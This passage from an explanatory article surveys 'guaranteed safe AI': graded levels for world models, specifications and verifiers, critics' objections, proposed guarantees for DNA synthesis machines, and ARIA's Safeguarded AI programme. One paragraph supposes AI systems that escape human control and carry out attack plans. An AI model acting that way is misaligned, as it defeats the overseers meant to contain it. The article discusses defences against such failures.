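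Dalrymple and colleagues grade possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The table shows the lowest and highest levels for each part and one in between.

| Part | Lowest level | A level in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none | 3: models of cause and effect, fully audited by human experts | 5: no model needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
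| Safety specification | 0: none | 4: logical rules that use neural networks to recognise some human concepts | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 8: automated testing with a known limit on what remains untested | 10: a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They consider a verifier of level 8 or above necessary for strong guarantees. The shield for the hot-water tank would reach level 9 because it gives a sound bound of zero on the probability of failure. Its handwritten rules would count as a level 3 specification. A gate that relies on a language model to interpret a written privacy policy has a level 2 specification, however good the rest of the system is.

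A high level for one part doesn't make up for a low level for another. At level 1, the world model is a learned simulator that nobody can inspect, so even a level 10 proof would show only that the system is safe in the simulator.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond directly to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, they say, the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If a policy is proven safe for $n$ steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, the policy is safe in the real world with probability at least

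$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this is 99% for 10 steps but 37% for 1,000. Safety is therefore much easier to guarantee over short periods, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time and requiring new verification before it continues. Ammann adds that proofs covering short periods can be enough if a verified backup controller is available, as in the Simplex architecture.

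The formula's weak point is $\varepsilon$, which someone has to estimate. For the car's brakes, an estimate made on dry roads would not hold on wet ones.

Their second response concerns AI systems that escape human control. In many of the most worrying scenarios, the system reliably carries out complicated plans, so it must be able to predict the world well. They argue that if such a system is possible, sufficiently accurate world models are possible too. This is a good argument against the claim that the world is unpredictable. But a system planning an attack needs only one plan that works, whereas a world model for a guarantee has to include every dangerous behaviour. The system's predictions may also come from a neural network that nobody can interpret.

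Finally, they say that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. If nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably no other method can ensure it either. This is a reason to prefer their approach to its rivals, but it doesn't settle whether anyone can obtain guarantees in open environments.

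### What the critics dispute

Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one method among several, but he thinks a world model only replaces one problem with another, because someone has to show that the model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather spend that time examining possible threats directly. Ammann replies that explicit models let other people find and correct mistakes. She also recommends monitoring a system after release, so that a backup can take over when observations contradict the model. But such a monitor can detect the mismatch too late, as it did on the wet road.

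Ammann names Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* as the other main critique. Dickson wrote that most advocates expect proofs of a 0% failure rate for complex systems in the physical world. Martinez Suñe called this inaccurate because the specification can include probabilities and the approach doesn't depend on ruling out every failure. The definition by Dalrymple and colleagues supports him.

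The disagreement is clearest for DNA synthesis machines, which someone could use to make a dangerous virus. Advocates have proposed several guarantees for these machines, and the guarantees differ greatly in how much biology they require.

The most ambitious proposal comes from Dalrymple and colleagues, who imagine an AI system that can verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications is below a set limit. Hatfield-Dodds says a similar proposal would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. According to Ammann, Dickson claims in an essay that predicting how dangerous a virus is would require simulating an entire human body at the molecular level.

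Ammann proposes a narrower test that avoids this simulation. It would compare every protein the virus can make with every protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether any pair would let the virus enter a cell. If no pair would, she argues, the virus can't infect a person. The test would reject some useful gene therapies, because they have to enter cells too. It would also miss harms that don't involve infecting people, such as a virus that destroys crops. Ammann acknowledges that a full defence built on this idea is beyond current capabilities.

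Omohundro proposes that a biosafety board approve a list of sequences and that the machine be provably unable to make any others. This proposal needs the least biology and seems by far the most achievable, because the machine only has to compare sequences. However, the proof would cover only compliance with the list, and the board would still have to judge which sequences are safe by ordinary scientific means.

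One commenter on Ammann's article, who had attended the workshop where *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* was drafted, complained that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when discussing whether guarantees are feasible, but about current and near-future AI in general when explaining why guarantees matter. The commenter called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter replied that the criticism was unfair to a proposal less than a year old, with several funded projects under way.

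Ammann largely accepts the distinction. She considers the approach best suited to areas that scientists understand well and that are not dominated by chaotic behaviour, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It is less suitable where safety depends on what individual people will do. She expects that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of useful work.

Dantas and colleagues searched the literature in May 2026 and found no system that gives formally grounded guarantees for whole tasks carried out by language-model agents. The monitoring methods they reviewed offer guarantees only for single steps or short periods.

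### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding an attempt to make such guarantees practical through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple launched. The programme published its first plan in early 2024. It aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. Its organisers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers.

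Both parts of the plan have changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million reserved for this work to software tools for modelling and verification.

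The second change appears in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026 by Ammann, who now directs the programme. Ammann judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

The tools are meant to let many AI agents build models and proofs together. Some researchers are working on a common language for systems that combine software, physical motion, chance and neural networks. Others are designing a database that accepts a statement only after checking its proof. As machines do more of the proving, safety will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, so another goal of the programme is to give people better ways to review them.

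Cybersecurity suits the approach because software has exact rules. An earlier US defence programme, HACMS, showed that formally verified components could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. The proofs took a lot of work, which grew quickly with the size of the system. Ammann expects AI to reduce this work.

In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly communicate over the internet. Ammann's May 2026 plan sets out goals and open questions but reports no measured results from the programme, which is due to end in late 2027.

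A firewall is a closed interface in the sense described above. Its designers can specify which messages may pass, and a proof could show that no others do. That proof would not show that a permitted command is safe for the power grid receiving it, which would require a model of the grid. The programme plans to move on to such physical systems as its tools improve.
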